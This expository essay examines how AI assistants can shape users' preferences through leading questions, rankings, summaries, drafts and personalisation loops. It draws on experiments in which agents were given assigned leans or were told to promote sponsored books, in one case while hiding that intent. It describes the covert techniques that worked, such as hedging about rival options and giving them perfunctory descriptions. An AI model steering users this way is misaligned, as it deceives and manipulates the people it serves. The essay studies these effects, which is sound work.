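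The anchoring results are harder to reconcile with Plott's view. Ariely and colleagues found that an anchor's influence did not shrink as people gained experience with a product, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it. The Las Vegas result also counts somewhat against Plott's view, since casino patrons presumably know more about betting than students do, though a casino gives them little practice in pricing bets.

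The dispute has limited importance for an assistant because Plott's process needs repetition and feedback, and a customer buying one laptop gets neither before she pays. Even if she has a stable preference that she would eventually discover, the assistant usually questions her while her answers still depend on how it asks.

A different objection concerns experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual test, a person rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and rates them all again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected one's goes down, and for decades psychologists took this as proof that the choice had changed her preference. Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved in 2010 that the test can show this effect even when preferences have not changed, as long as ratings measure preferences imperfectly and choices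 partly follow preferences.

Suppose a student's true values are 7 for the lighter laptop and 6 for the cheaper one, and her ratings scatter randomly around those values. On the first round she happens to rate both at 6, then chooses the lighter one with a probability of 0.8. On the second round her ratings average 7 and 6, whatever she chose. The chosen laptop therefore leads by 1 point 80 per cent of the time and trails by 1 point 20 per cent of the time, an average lead of 0.6. Because the first ratings were tied, the choice appears to have added 0.6 points, when it only revealed which laptop she already preferred.

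Chen and Risen also had people complete both sets of ratings before choosing, and the gap still appeared, although the choice could not have caused it. Their proof shows that a study needs to subtract the gap found in a group like this one, not that choosing never changes preferences. Kanwal and Tran, who review the later research, conclude that choices do change preferences, mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to random anchors, because the digits of a social security number contain no information about a person's taste in keyboards or wine.

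An assistant's developers could easily make the same mistake. If users rate a laptop more highly after picking it from the assistant's list, picking it may have changed their minds, or their choice may have revealed a preference that their first ratings didn't capture.

### What a leading question does to the estimate

A question that changes people's answers also distorts the calculations an assistant uses to learn from them. In the earlier example, price-first customers name the cheaper laptop 80 per cent of the time, and battery-first customers name it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the assistant mentions the price difference just before asking. Price-first customers answer as before, but half of the battery-first customers now name the cheaper laptop.

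The customer says "the cheaper one". The correct probability that she puts price first is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.62. An assistant that still uses the old figure of 30 per cent gets 0.73, because it ignores how mentioning price influenced her answer. If it asks more questions of the same kind and she keeps giving the same answer, both estimates rise, but the second remains too high.

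| Times she says "the cheaper one" | Probability of price-first, ignoring the effect | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Twice | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Three times | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Over a long conversation, a battery-first customer who names the cheaper laptop half the time will still give enough contrary answers for the assistant to identify her eventually, though more slowly than it should. But if the mention of price makes her name the cheaper laptop more than about 56 per cent of the time, each new question makes the assistant, on average, more confident of the wrong conclusion. Asking a leading question also lowers the question's expected value to the customer from about 0.32 to about 0.15, even if the assistant does the arithmetic correctly.

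Whether the resulting recommendation is a mistake depends on how the mention of price affected her. If it swayed only her reply, the longer-lasting laptop is still worth 7.0 to her and the cheaper one 5.3, so recommending the cheaper one leaves her 1.7 worse off. If it raised the weight she puts on price, she loses nothing by her new weights, because under the logit rule a person who names each of two options half the time values them equally. She gives the same answers at the same rate in both cases. An assistant could estimate the size of the effect by mentioning price first to some users and battery life first to others, but it could not tell from that comparison whether the mention had swayed only their replies or changed how much they care about price.

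### Assistants that help users form preferences

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) accept that users construct preferences and argue that assistants should help them do it. They write that most assistants treat the user as an expert who could state every preference if asked. Their example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which determines where she can walk safely. Asking her what lug depth she wants is useless until someone explains it to her.

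Their model of such a user, CoPref, starts with a target, which is a product whose every feature is what she would want. At first she is aware of only a few of these features. The assistant can make her aware of others, but the way to do so depends on the feature. She can answer a plain question about some features, such as price. For others she has to see examples first, because she knows what she likes only when she sees it. A third group needs a technical explanation, such as how the fabrics viscose and lyocell differ. Once the assistant takes the right step, she starts using the feature to judge products.

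Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people, who imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. They could answer, say they did not care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature, but which features they asked about varied from person to person. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation.

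The study shows that examples and explanations get people to answer, but not whether those answers reflect lasting preferences, because the researchers counted any written preference as a success and did not ask again later. They also did not show different examples to different groups. If someone has no view on necklines and sees four pictures, what she writes may well depend on which pictures she was shown.

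The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated users based on real customers' records from H&M (clothes), MovieLens (films) and Goodreads (books). An AI agent talks with the simulated user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features she has become aware of. The agent succeeds only if she picks the target, which is the last item the real person bought or rated highly.

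The highest score any of the five models tested got in any catalogue was 56 per cent, which GPT-5.2 reached with clothes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received the user's full preferences at the start and 27.6 per cent when it had to draw them out, so searching was not the difficulty. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent when plain questions could uncover every feature and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations.

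No model offered technical explanations unprompted, so the users never became aware of features that required one. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. The agents also tended to describe example products by features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent. This suggests that fuller descriptions help even without a better model, though newer models may do better.

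### Whether the benchmarks could detect steering

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that one example or explanation is always enough to form a preference, and that the user never forgets or revises it. More important for the question of influence, CoPref also assumes that what the user would want for each feature is fixed by the target before the conversation starts. The agent can reveal that she wants a deep tread but cannot make her want a shallow one. Despite its name, CoPref is therefore closer to Plott's discovered preferences than to the preferences that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students assembled as they answered.

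CoShop could detect some steering. If an agent secretly favoured one brand and mentioned only the features on which that brand does well, users would often pick the wrong item and the agent's score would fall. But the score would also fall if the agent were merely bad at describing products, and slanted advice would count as a success whenever the favoured brand happened to be the target. CoShop could not detect an agent's tendency to persuade users to care about different things, because the simulated users' preferences are fixed.

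*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel booking, allows for more kinds of change. Its simulated users leave some requirements unstated, are flexible about others, and sometimes want things that are unavailable. They also have "triggered preferences", which form only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates might want them once the agent shows her a shoe that has them.

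Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of five models, but it met every preference in fewer than 30 per cent of tasks. Triggered preferences were hardest in the shopping tasks, where Claude scored 0.23 out of 1 on them and 0.80 on fixed requirements that the user had left unstated. In the travel tasks, it scored 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.88 on unstated fixed requirements. Adding a prompt that told the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve their results.

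A triggered preference is in the simulator's instructions from the start, with an order to reveal it only if the agent mentions that feature, so the agent can uncover the preference but cannot influence it. The fallback rules make *ACCORD* slightly better than CoShop at capturing steering. For example, one user wants a non-GMO protein powder, but her satisfaction with a powder that lacks this feature would still be 4 out of 10. She reveals this flexibility only if the agent reports difficulty. An agent that falsely claimed difficulty could talk her into another product, but it would lose points for the unmet preference. As in CoShop, the score would not distinguish deception from a poor search.

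Testing whether an agent changes what users want would require simulated users whose preferences can change, and evidence about how real people's preferences change. A developer could then have the same simulated users interact with a neutral agent and a slanted one, and compare what they want afterward.

### When there is no settled preference

Suppose a customer choosing a laptop has never weighed price against battery life. She says she prefers the cheaper laptop if the assistant mentions price first, and the one with the longer battery life if it mentions battery life first. She had no earlier ranking for the assistant to preserve. Shopping without the assistant would not reveal one either, because the first advertisement or shop display she saw could influence her in the same way. So for her, learning a preference "without shaping it" cannot mean having no effect on what she ends up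 wanting.

When an assistant helps a customer choose between two laptops, avoiding influence can mean that her choice does not depend on things she would consider irrelevant, such as which feature came up first or which laptop earns the assistant a commission. Randomizing the order of features across customers would stop either laptop from gaining an advantage on average. It would not help the individual customer much, since her choice would then depend on the order she happened to get.

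The assistant can do more for her if it recognises that she is undecided, but the two-customer model can't represent this. In that model, a probability of 0.5 means only that the assistant doesn't know which of the two kinds of customer she is. Suppose the assistant adds a third kind, the undecided customer, who nine times out of ten names the laptop that does better on whichever feature came up first. For simplicity, suppose also that the order of the features doesn't affect the other two kinds. All three start with a probability of one third.

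The assistant asks a customer to choose between two laptops, mentioning price first, and she answers "the cheaper one". It then asks about a similar pair, mentioning battery life first, and she answers "the longer-lasting one". The probability of those two answers is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, if she cares most about price, 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, if she cares most about battery life, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, if she is undecided. The probability that she is undecided therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.69. If the assistant had not considered that she might be undecided, it would have put the probability that she cares most about price at 0.43 and recommended the cheaper laptop. Now it can tell her that her answers changed with the question, explain the tradeoffs between the laptops, and record her as undecided until she makes up her mind.

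## How recommendations, rankings and summaries move choices

An assistant's recommendations, rankings, summaries and drafts can each change what a user buys, even if the questions it asked her beforehand were neutral. Recommending a laptop singles it out as the favourite, and ranking ten laptops directs her attention to the first few. A summary of customer reviews includes some facts and omits others, and a draft of her message to the seller fills in whatever she left unsaid.

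To measure such effects, researchers often let chance decide which option the assistant favours, as Salvi and colleagues did with their sponsored eBooks.

### Advice to professional analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that, in expert work, the AI agent does the labour while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. The analysts had to work out whether the programme made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it.

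Each analyst made four decisions about method. Each decision had two defensible answers, and the choice between them affected how effective the programme appeared. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would lean towards. The analysts did not know about this. The agent had to make the best honest case for that answer without misrepresenting the data, and to drop it if the evidence went against it.

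*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news article, reports how often analysts chose the agent's side on each decision.

| Decision | Options | Matched the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
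| How to compare farms | By changes over time, or by levels after adjusting for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts' choices matched the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time. Because a coin flip set the lean, an analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time, so the agent changed fewer than 86 per cent of the decisions. Suppose the lean determines a decision with probability f, and otherwise the analyst picks what she would have picked anyway. The expected match rate is then f + (1 − f) ÷ 2, which equals 0.86 when f is 0.72. This agrees with the main estimate by Herdağdelen and colleagues, who found that reversing the agent's lean changed the share of analysts choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

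Even when the agent's lean decided the choice, the analyst would have chosen the same option without it about half the time. By this estimate, the agent's leans changed about 36 per cent of decisions. The estimate assumes that nobody rejected an option because the agent favoured it, and that each analyst would have chosen one of the same two options without the lean.

*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes some analysts who had already taken a side before an AI agent argued for its own. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Because people sometimes change their minds without any opposition, the second figure should be subtracted from the first, which leaves about 54 percentage points that come from the agent's disagreement.

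This is good evidence that choices changed, but the cause could be a changed belief, a changed preference or neither. An analyst might learn a sound reason to compare changes over time, or might go along with the agent to finish the job. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The weighting decision comes closest to a preference, since weighting farms equally treats each farmer's gain as equally important, while weighting by production gives more importance to large farms. An analyst who switches may have come to care about different farmers, or may have treated the choice as a technical detail.

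The agent also favoured one final recommendation over the other, but this had a weaker effect. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the opposite. The main statistical model estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, adds that a simpler analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only an effect in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, so the result is uncertain in either analysis.

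By that stage, the analysts had less room to follow the agent's last piece of advice, because they had a numerical estimate of the programme's effect and a target to compare it with, a productivity increase of 3 to 4 per cent. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the direction the agent favoured on those decisions was enough to predict 82 per cent of recommendations to expand or end the programme correctly, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent that has little success arguing for a conclusion can therefore still affect it considerably through advice on method. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated with a new group.

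### Whose judgement the analysts thought it was

After the task, 52 per cent of the analysts who answered the questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it the leading role. Analysts' confidence did not indicate the agent's influence either, since those who had followed it closely were about as confident as the others.

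Most participants remembered their decisions accurately. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

It is easy to read too much into the 15 per cent figure, because someone who has to justify a statistical method normally gives reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested them. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's independence. Still, the answers show that an outsider could not have detected the influence by reading the analysts' explanations. The analysts' reasons at least supported the option they had chosen, unlike those of the jam shoppers who explained why they had chosen a product they had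 in fact rejected.

The trial covered only one task, and the researchers made the agent favor certain methods more strongly so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly or set out both options. Because every option was defensible, the trial does not show how well analysts resist bad advice. The analysts answered the questionnaire at the end of the experiment, so it does not show whether they would choose the same methods a month later without the agent.

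The trial also did not include a randomly chosen group without an agent. Eleven analysts chose to work without the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. They were less experienced on average, so the comparison does not show that the agent prevented errors, but it suggests why an analyst might reasonably want the agent's help despite its leanings.

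### Leans that nobody assigned

An agent can favour one side even when nobody has assigned it one. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people the same moral dilemmas. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked the same question the other way round.

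An adviser with a similar bias towards the status quo might tend to recommend keeping an old laptop, whatever its owner cares about. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether anyone followed the models' advice, and moral dilemmas are very different from shopping decisions. But the analysts' trial gives some reason to expect that people would often follow biased advice when neither option is clearly better.

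A shared leaning can also mislead people who compare several opinions. OBOZ.UA raises the case of research teams that use models with the same leanings. Suppose five teams analyse the same farm programme and all choose yield per hectare as their measure. If all five used the same agent, their agreement may largely reflect that agent's leaning rather than five separate judgements.

An assistant's suggestion can lead people to answer a question when they would otherwise have said they did not know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they did not know. When people saw the AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, they were far less willing to admit that they did not know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence almost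 doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

Those questions had correct answers, so the experiments are evidence of changed answers, and probably of changed beliefs, but not of changed preferences. The result is still a problem for an assistant trying to recognise undecided users. If the assistant names a favourite laptop before asking a customer for hers, a customer who would have said "I'm not sure" may confidently agree, and the assistant may then record a settled preference she did not have.

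### Sponsored recommendations

The agent in the analysts' trial had to argue honestly, whereas the persuading chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiments was told to get people to take sponsored eBooks. The researchers compared this chatbot with a search page and with a neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first. They also tested two other versions of the persuading chatbot. In one, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. In the other, the chatbot was told to hide its intent.

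| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

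The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The study was designed to detect a difference of about ten points, so labels may help a little, but most of the effect remained. To hide its intent, the chatbot had to tone down its promotion, and the share choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 points, though it was still well above the share with the neutral chatbot.

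Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias. Those who did identified the books it had promoted with 80.1 per cent accuracy. The accuracy figures in the table are much lower because they count everyone who reported no bias as zero.

The result held across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no significant differences between them. An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), used a narrower task in which people chatted for about ten minutes about two books. Unlike most shoppers, they could earn a bonus for answering questions about the books afterwards, which gave them an extra reason to listen to the chatbot. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study chose from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which is closer to a real shop.

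To test whether the chatbot made people want the sponsored books or only pick them, Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between any two groups. They conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction, since people who had been talked into a book they didn't want should have taken the dollar more often.

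The exchange is a weaker test than that conclusion suggests. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few can have cared much about their choice. A reader who would be equally happy with several thrillers is not much worse off when a chatbot picks one for her. Persuasion changed the choices of only about four in ten people, compared with no promotion. If those people had been ten percentage points less likely to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by four points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

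Participants then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books had sponsors, and chose between book and dollar again. The share keeping their book fell five percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up. This resembles the test of telling the student that the four-hour battery figure was a misprint, except that learning a chatbot had a motive to praise a book does not tell the reader which parts of the praise were exaggerated. People might also give up a book they still want because they resent the manipulation.

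The experiment gives strong evidence that choices changed but little evidence about preferences. Each participant completed a single session, with a median length of about 11 minutes. The researchers did not test whether anyone's taste in books had changed or whether the choices would last beyond that session.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot whose replies contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled advertisements. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they knew about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. The ratings show that people can like advice without knowing that it is advertising, but they do not measure whether the advertisements changed what anyone bought or wanted.

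### Rankings and displayed ratings

A ranking can change what people choose without an argument for any option, because people tend to look at the first few items and skip the rest. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) examined Expedia searches in which hotels appeared in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but among the hotels they clicked on, position did not affect which one they booked.

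Suppose the student opens the first laptop in a list 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 40 per cent of the time, and buys the better of those she opens. By her own weights, the cheaper laptop is better. If it comes first and the lighter one comes fourth, she buys the cheaper one 90 per cent of the time. If the two swap places, she buys the cheaper one 40 per cent of the time. She then buys the lighter one 54 per cent of the time, which is how often she opens it but not the cheaper one. Her weights and her beliefs about any laptop she has opened stay the same throughout.

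Salvi and colleagues found smaller effects from placement alone. In the chat, the sponsored book came first among five in a carousel that people swiped through, and they chose it about seven percentage points above chance. On the search page, where two of every ten books were moved to the top of each page, the effect was not statistically significant. People in this task had time to look around, whereas an assistant that reads out one laptop and waits for an answer gives that laptop a much greater advantage.

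Many lists also show a predicted rating, such as "4.5 stars for you". A prediction can act as an anchor, like the social security digits that affected what people would pay for wine. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed people a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system, then asked them to rate a television programme after watching it. Those who had seen a high rating gave higher ratings. In another experiment, the researchers raised or lowered the system's predictions for jokes by different amounts, and people's ratings shifted roughly in proportion.

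The system's rating had less effect on people's own ratings when they thought the system was unreliable. This suggests that they treated it partly as information about quality and did not merely copy a number, even though they had watched the programme themselves. The system's rating may have changed how much they enjoyed the programme, which would be a change in preference, or only the number they reported, which would make the record of their preference wrong. Either could explain the results, and because people gave their ratings immediately after viewing, we can't tell whether any change lasted. In later experiments with songs, Adomavicius and colleagues found that randomly assigned recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. That makes copying a number a less likely explanation, though an anchor can also influence the price someone is willing to pay.

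Anchored ratings can also make a recommender appear more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3 stars on her own, but the system displays a prediction of 4.5 and her rating moves a third of the way towards it. She reports 3.5. The prediction was off by 1.5 stars, but the system records an error of only 1. It will also treat the extra half star as evidence of her taste when it updates her user model.

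### Summaries and descriptions

A summary can change a ranking even when every statement in it is true. The student gives battery life half the total weight, and the cheaper laptop is slightly better on that feature. Suppose an assistant summarises both laptops by price and weight alone. Using only the summary, she scores the cheaper laptop at 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4, or 3.2, and the lighter one at 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9, or 3.3. Leaving out battery life for both laptops has reversed the ranking, although she values each feature as much as before. She has no reason to doubt the result unless she thinks to ask about battery life.

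Summaries can also change the tone of what they condense. Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared language models' summaries with the original texts and found that a substantial minority framed the matter differently. They also found that people who read a model's summaries of product reviews were more likely to say they would buy the product than people who read the reviews themselves. The study measured stated intentions after a single reading, and the difference could reflect a more favourable belief about the product as easily as a greater desire for it.

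Salvi and colleagues' chat transcripts provide evidence on real selections, because each chatbot had to describe the books it offered. The neutral chatbot used the books' original descriptions. The persuading chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. It added caveats or warnings to the unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

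Conversations in which the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly were also the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. Tailoring the description to the reader was associated with sponsored choices too, but less strongly. Praise had no clear association, probably because the chatbot praised almost every sponsored book, leaving too little variation to analyse.

The chatbots chose these techniques in response to each reader, so the associations do not prove that hedging caused the choices. A reader who was already starting to prefer a sponsored book might have prompted the chatbot to criticise its rivals more. The comparison with the chatbot that hid its intent gives some support for a causal effect. That chatbot wrote only 29 extra words about sponsored books, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Its success rate was also lower, and differences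 in persuasive technique accounted statistically for 57 per cent of that shortfall.

If an assistant sways choices largely by neglecting the options it isn't promoting, checking its claims will not fully protect a user. She could verify every sentence about the sponsored book and still not learn what was good about the other four.

### Drafts

When an assistant drafts a message, it has to decide things the user did not mention, such as how strongly she feels and which reasons she would give. The student might ask for an email to her parents about a new laptop. If the draft gives "it has to be light" as her main reason and she sends it unchanged, her parents will believe that weight matters most to her. The assistant may believe this too if it later reads the email as a stated preference.

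In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI assistance. Another 11,091 people judged the writers without knowing who had used AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had used it. Many writers objected to such distortions but still preferred the assisted text, even after the researchers had made them aware of the problem.

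A writer's approval of a draft is therefore poor evidence that it expresses what she thinks. She may prefer the assisted version because it reads better, even if it states a stronger opinion than her own. A further 8,798 readers trusted assisted writers more and found the AI's writing more persuasive when it distorted more. These findings concern what writers expressed and what readers came to believe, and do not establish that the writers adopted the opinions in the drafts.

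*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, reviews several other experiments that gave writers an assistant with a slant. Arnold and colleagues found that people wrote more positive reviews when given positive suggestions and more negative reviews when given negative ones. In another experiment, people whose assistant favoured or opposed social media were more likely to argue for the assistant's side than people who wrote without suggestions. Longer suggestions may have a greater effect. A slant can also be unintentional. For example, Indian authors who used an AI system described their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms.

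A biased writing assistant could change what people write without changing what they think, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes after they had finished writing. In two experiments with more than 2,500 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about social and political issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The surveys showed that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants had not noticed the bias or its influence.

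Participants who saw similar suggestions as ordinary text, instead of receiving them while they wrote, had smaller shifts in attitude. Writing with the suggestions therefore had an effect beyond that of reading the arguments. People may come to regard an argument as their own after accepting it into their text, as the analysts did when they repeated their agent's reasons.

Warning participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the change in their attitudes, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. The labels on sponsored books had a similarly limited effect. One difficulty is that a person who is warned learns that something has influenced her, but not what she would have thought without it, so she does not know how far to correct her opinion.

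Of the experiments on AI assistants described here, this one comes closest to demonstrating a preference shift, because support for one policy over another is a ranking of options. But the suggestions contained arguments, so people may have learned new facts about a policy while still caring about the same outcomes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so the experiment doesn't show how long the new attitudes lasted. Research on other kinds of attitude is mixed. According to *When Stereotypes GTG*, counterexamples to stereotypes can briefly reduce implicit biases, but lasting change is difficult, whereas new information changes weaker attitudes more easily.

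## What adapting to one user adds

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study used the chatbot for a single session, but a student may use the same assistant for years. Personalisation means changing an assistant's output to fit its user model. For example, if the assistant remembers that she bought the lighter laptop, it can suggest a light monitor without asking her again. But if it misunderstood what she wanted the first time, or talked her into the lighter laptop, its later suggestions will build on that mistake.

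### How assistants adapt after training

Developers can adapt an assistant to one person without retraining its language model. The methods differ in what the system stores about the person and how it uses that information in the next answer.

| Method | What the system keeps about the student | How it affects the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | Separate notes, such as "carries her laptop to lectures" | The system adds the notes that seem relevant to the model's prompt |
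| Written profile | A summary of her tastes and habits | The summary goes into the prompt |
| Retrieval of past chats | The chats themselves | A search finds passages that resemble her new request and adds them to the prompt |
| Steering vector | A list of numbers computed from her corrections | The system adds the numbers to the model's internal calculations as it writes |

A language model can write the profile. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had one read two weeks of a person's chats in chunks and build up a profile as it went. They then added the profile to a prompt telling the assistant to personalise its answer. Commercial assistants can draw on much more than chats. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

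A steering vector skips the written description. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compute one from ordinary corrections such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation":

1. For each past conversation, the system records the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model as it writes, for its first reply and for a reply after the user's correction.
2. It subtracts the first set of numbers from the second.
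3. It averages these differences across the user's conversations.
4. When she asks something new, it multiplies the average by a chosen strength and adds the result to the hidden state.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for brevity and one for topic. A user's correction in one conversation changes them by (2, 1), and a correction in another by (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), which keeps the shared request for brevity and cancels the changes of topic. Real hidden states contain thousands of unlabeled numbers. The method works only if a user's corrections have something in common.

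Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles, using topics that were absent from each user's history. For the smaller of two models, the best version raised the Elo score, a rating scale borrowed from chess, from 1364 to 1605. A gap of that size means the steered model wins about 80 per cent of direct comparisons with the unsteered one. Controls using other users' vectors and reversed vectors indicated that the gain came from the individual user's direction. In a separate test, the model had to respect a preference the user had expressed before a long stretch of unrelated conversation. Steering raised its success rate from 68.8 to 76.4 per cent.

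*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which keeps no profile of the individual. It trains a fixed set of response styles in advance, such as warm or impersonal and concise or thorough. A small classifier then picks a style, or a combination, based on the current request or conversation. The same student can get a short answer when she is in a shop and a long one when she is revising for an exam. This method fitted users' preferences better than the methods it was compared with, including a prompt that described the desired style.

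Language models judged the fit in both studies, and many of the users were simulated, so the gains show that replies better matched a description of a person, but not how much a real person would benefit. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment provides some evidence from real people. Giving Claude a person's earlier choices raised its accuracy by nine percentage points.

The student can read a written note such as "prefers light laptops" and correct it, but she can't tell from a list of numbers what the system has concluded about her.

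### The personalisation loop

An assistant uses its user model to select what the student sees. She can choose only from that selection, and the assistant then updates the model based on her choice. Suppose the assistant decides that she likes light laptops and shows her five of them, and she buys one. Her purchase should not change the assistant's estimate of how much she cares about weight, because someone who cared only about battery life would also have bought a light laptop from that list. An assistant that ignores how it made the list will treat the purchase as more evidence that she likes light laptops.

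So far, the loop distorts only the user model. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, examine what happens if recommendations change the user as well. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length one. The smaller the angle between the two arrows, the more she likes the item. Her affinity for it is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and negative for dislike. After each recommendation, her taste changes to

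new taste = taste + step size × affinity × item

and the model then rescales the new arrow to length one. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. When she likes the item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 plus the step size.

For example, with a step size of 0.5, a user's taste might lie 40 degrees from the recommended item. The tangent of 40 degrees is 0.84. Dividing it by 1.5 gives 0.56, the tangent of about 29 degrees, and dividing by 1.5 again gives 0.37, the tangent of about 20 degrees.

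Now there is also a rival item that suits her better, 35 degrees from her taste on the other side. The recommender guesses wrong and shows her only the poorer match.

| Times she has seen the recommended item | Angle to that item | Affinity for it | Angle to the rival | Affinity for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40° | 0.77 | 35° | 0.82 |
| One | 29° | 0.87 | 46° | 0.70 |
| Two | 20° | 0.94 | 55° | 0.58 |

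After a single showing, the wrong guess has become right. Her ratings of the item rise with each showing, so the recommender appears to be learning her taste when it is creating it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly showing a person any one item she likes even slightly will eventually align her taste with it completely. Earning high ratings is therefore almost trivial in their model. The recommender needs to know only one item she likes at the start, which doesn't have to be her favourite. Repeating an item she dislikes would drive her taste away from it. Her taste can still converge if each recommendation sways her less than the one before. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item falls to one eleventh of its original value after ten showings.

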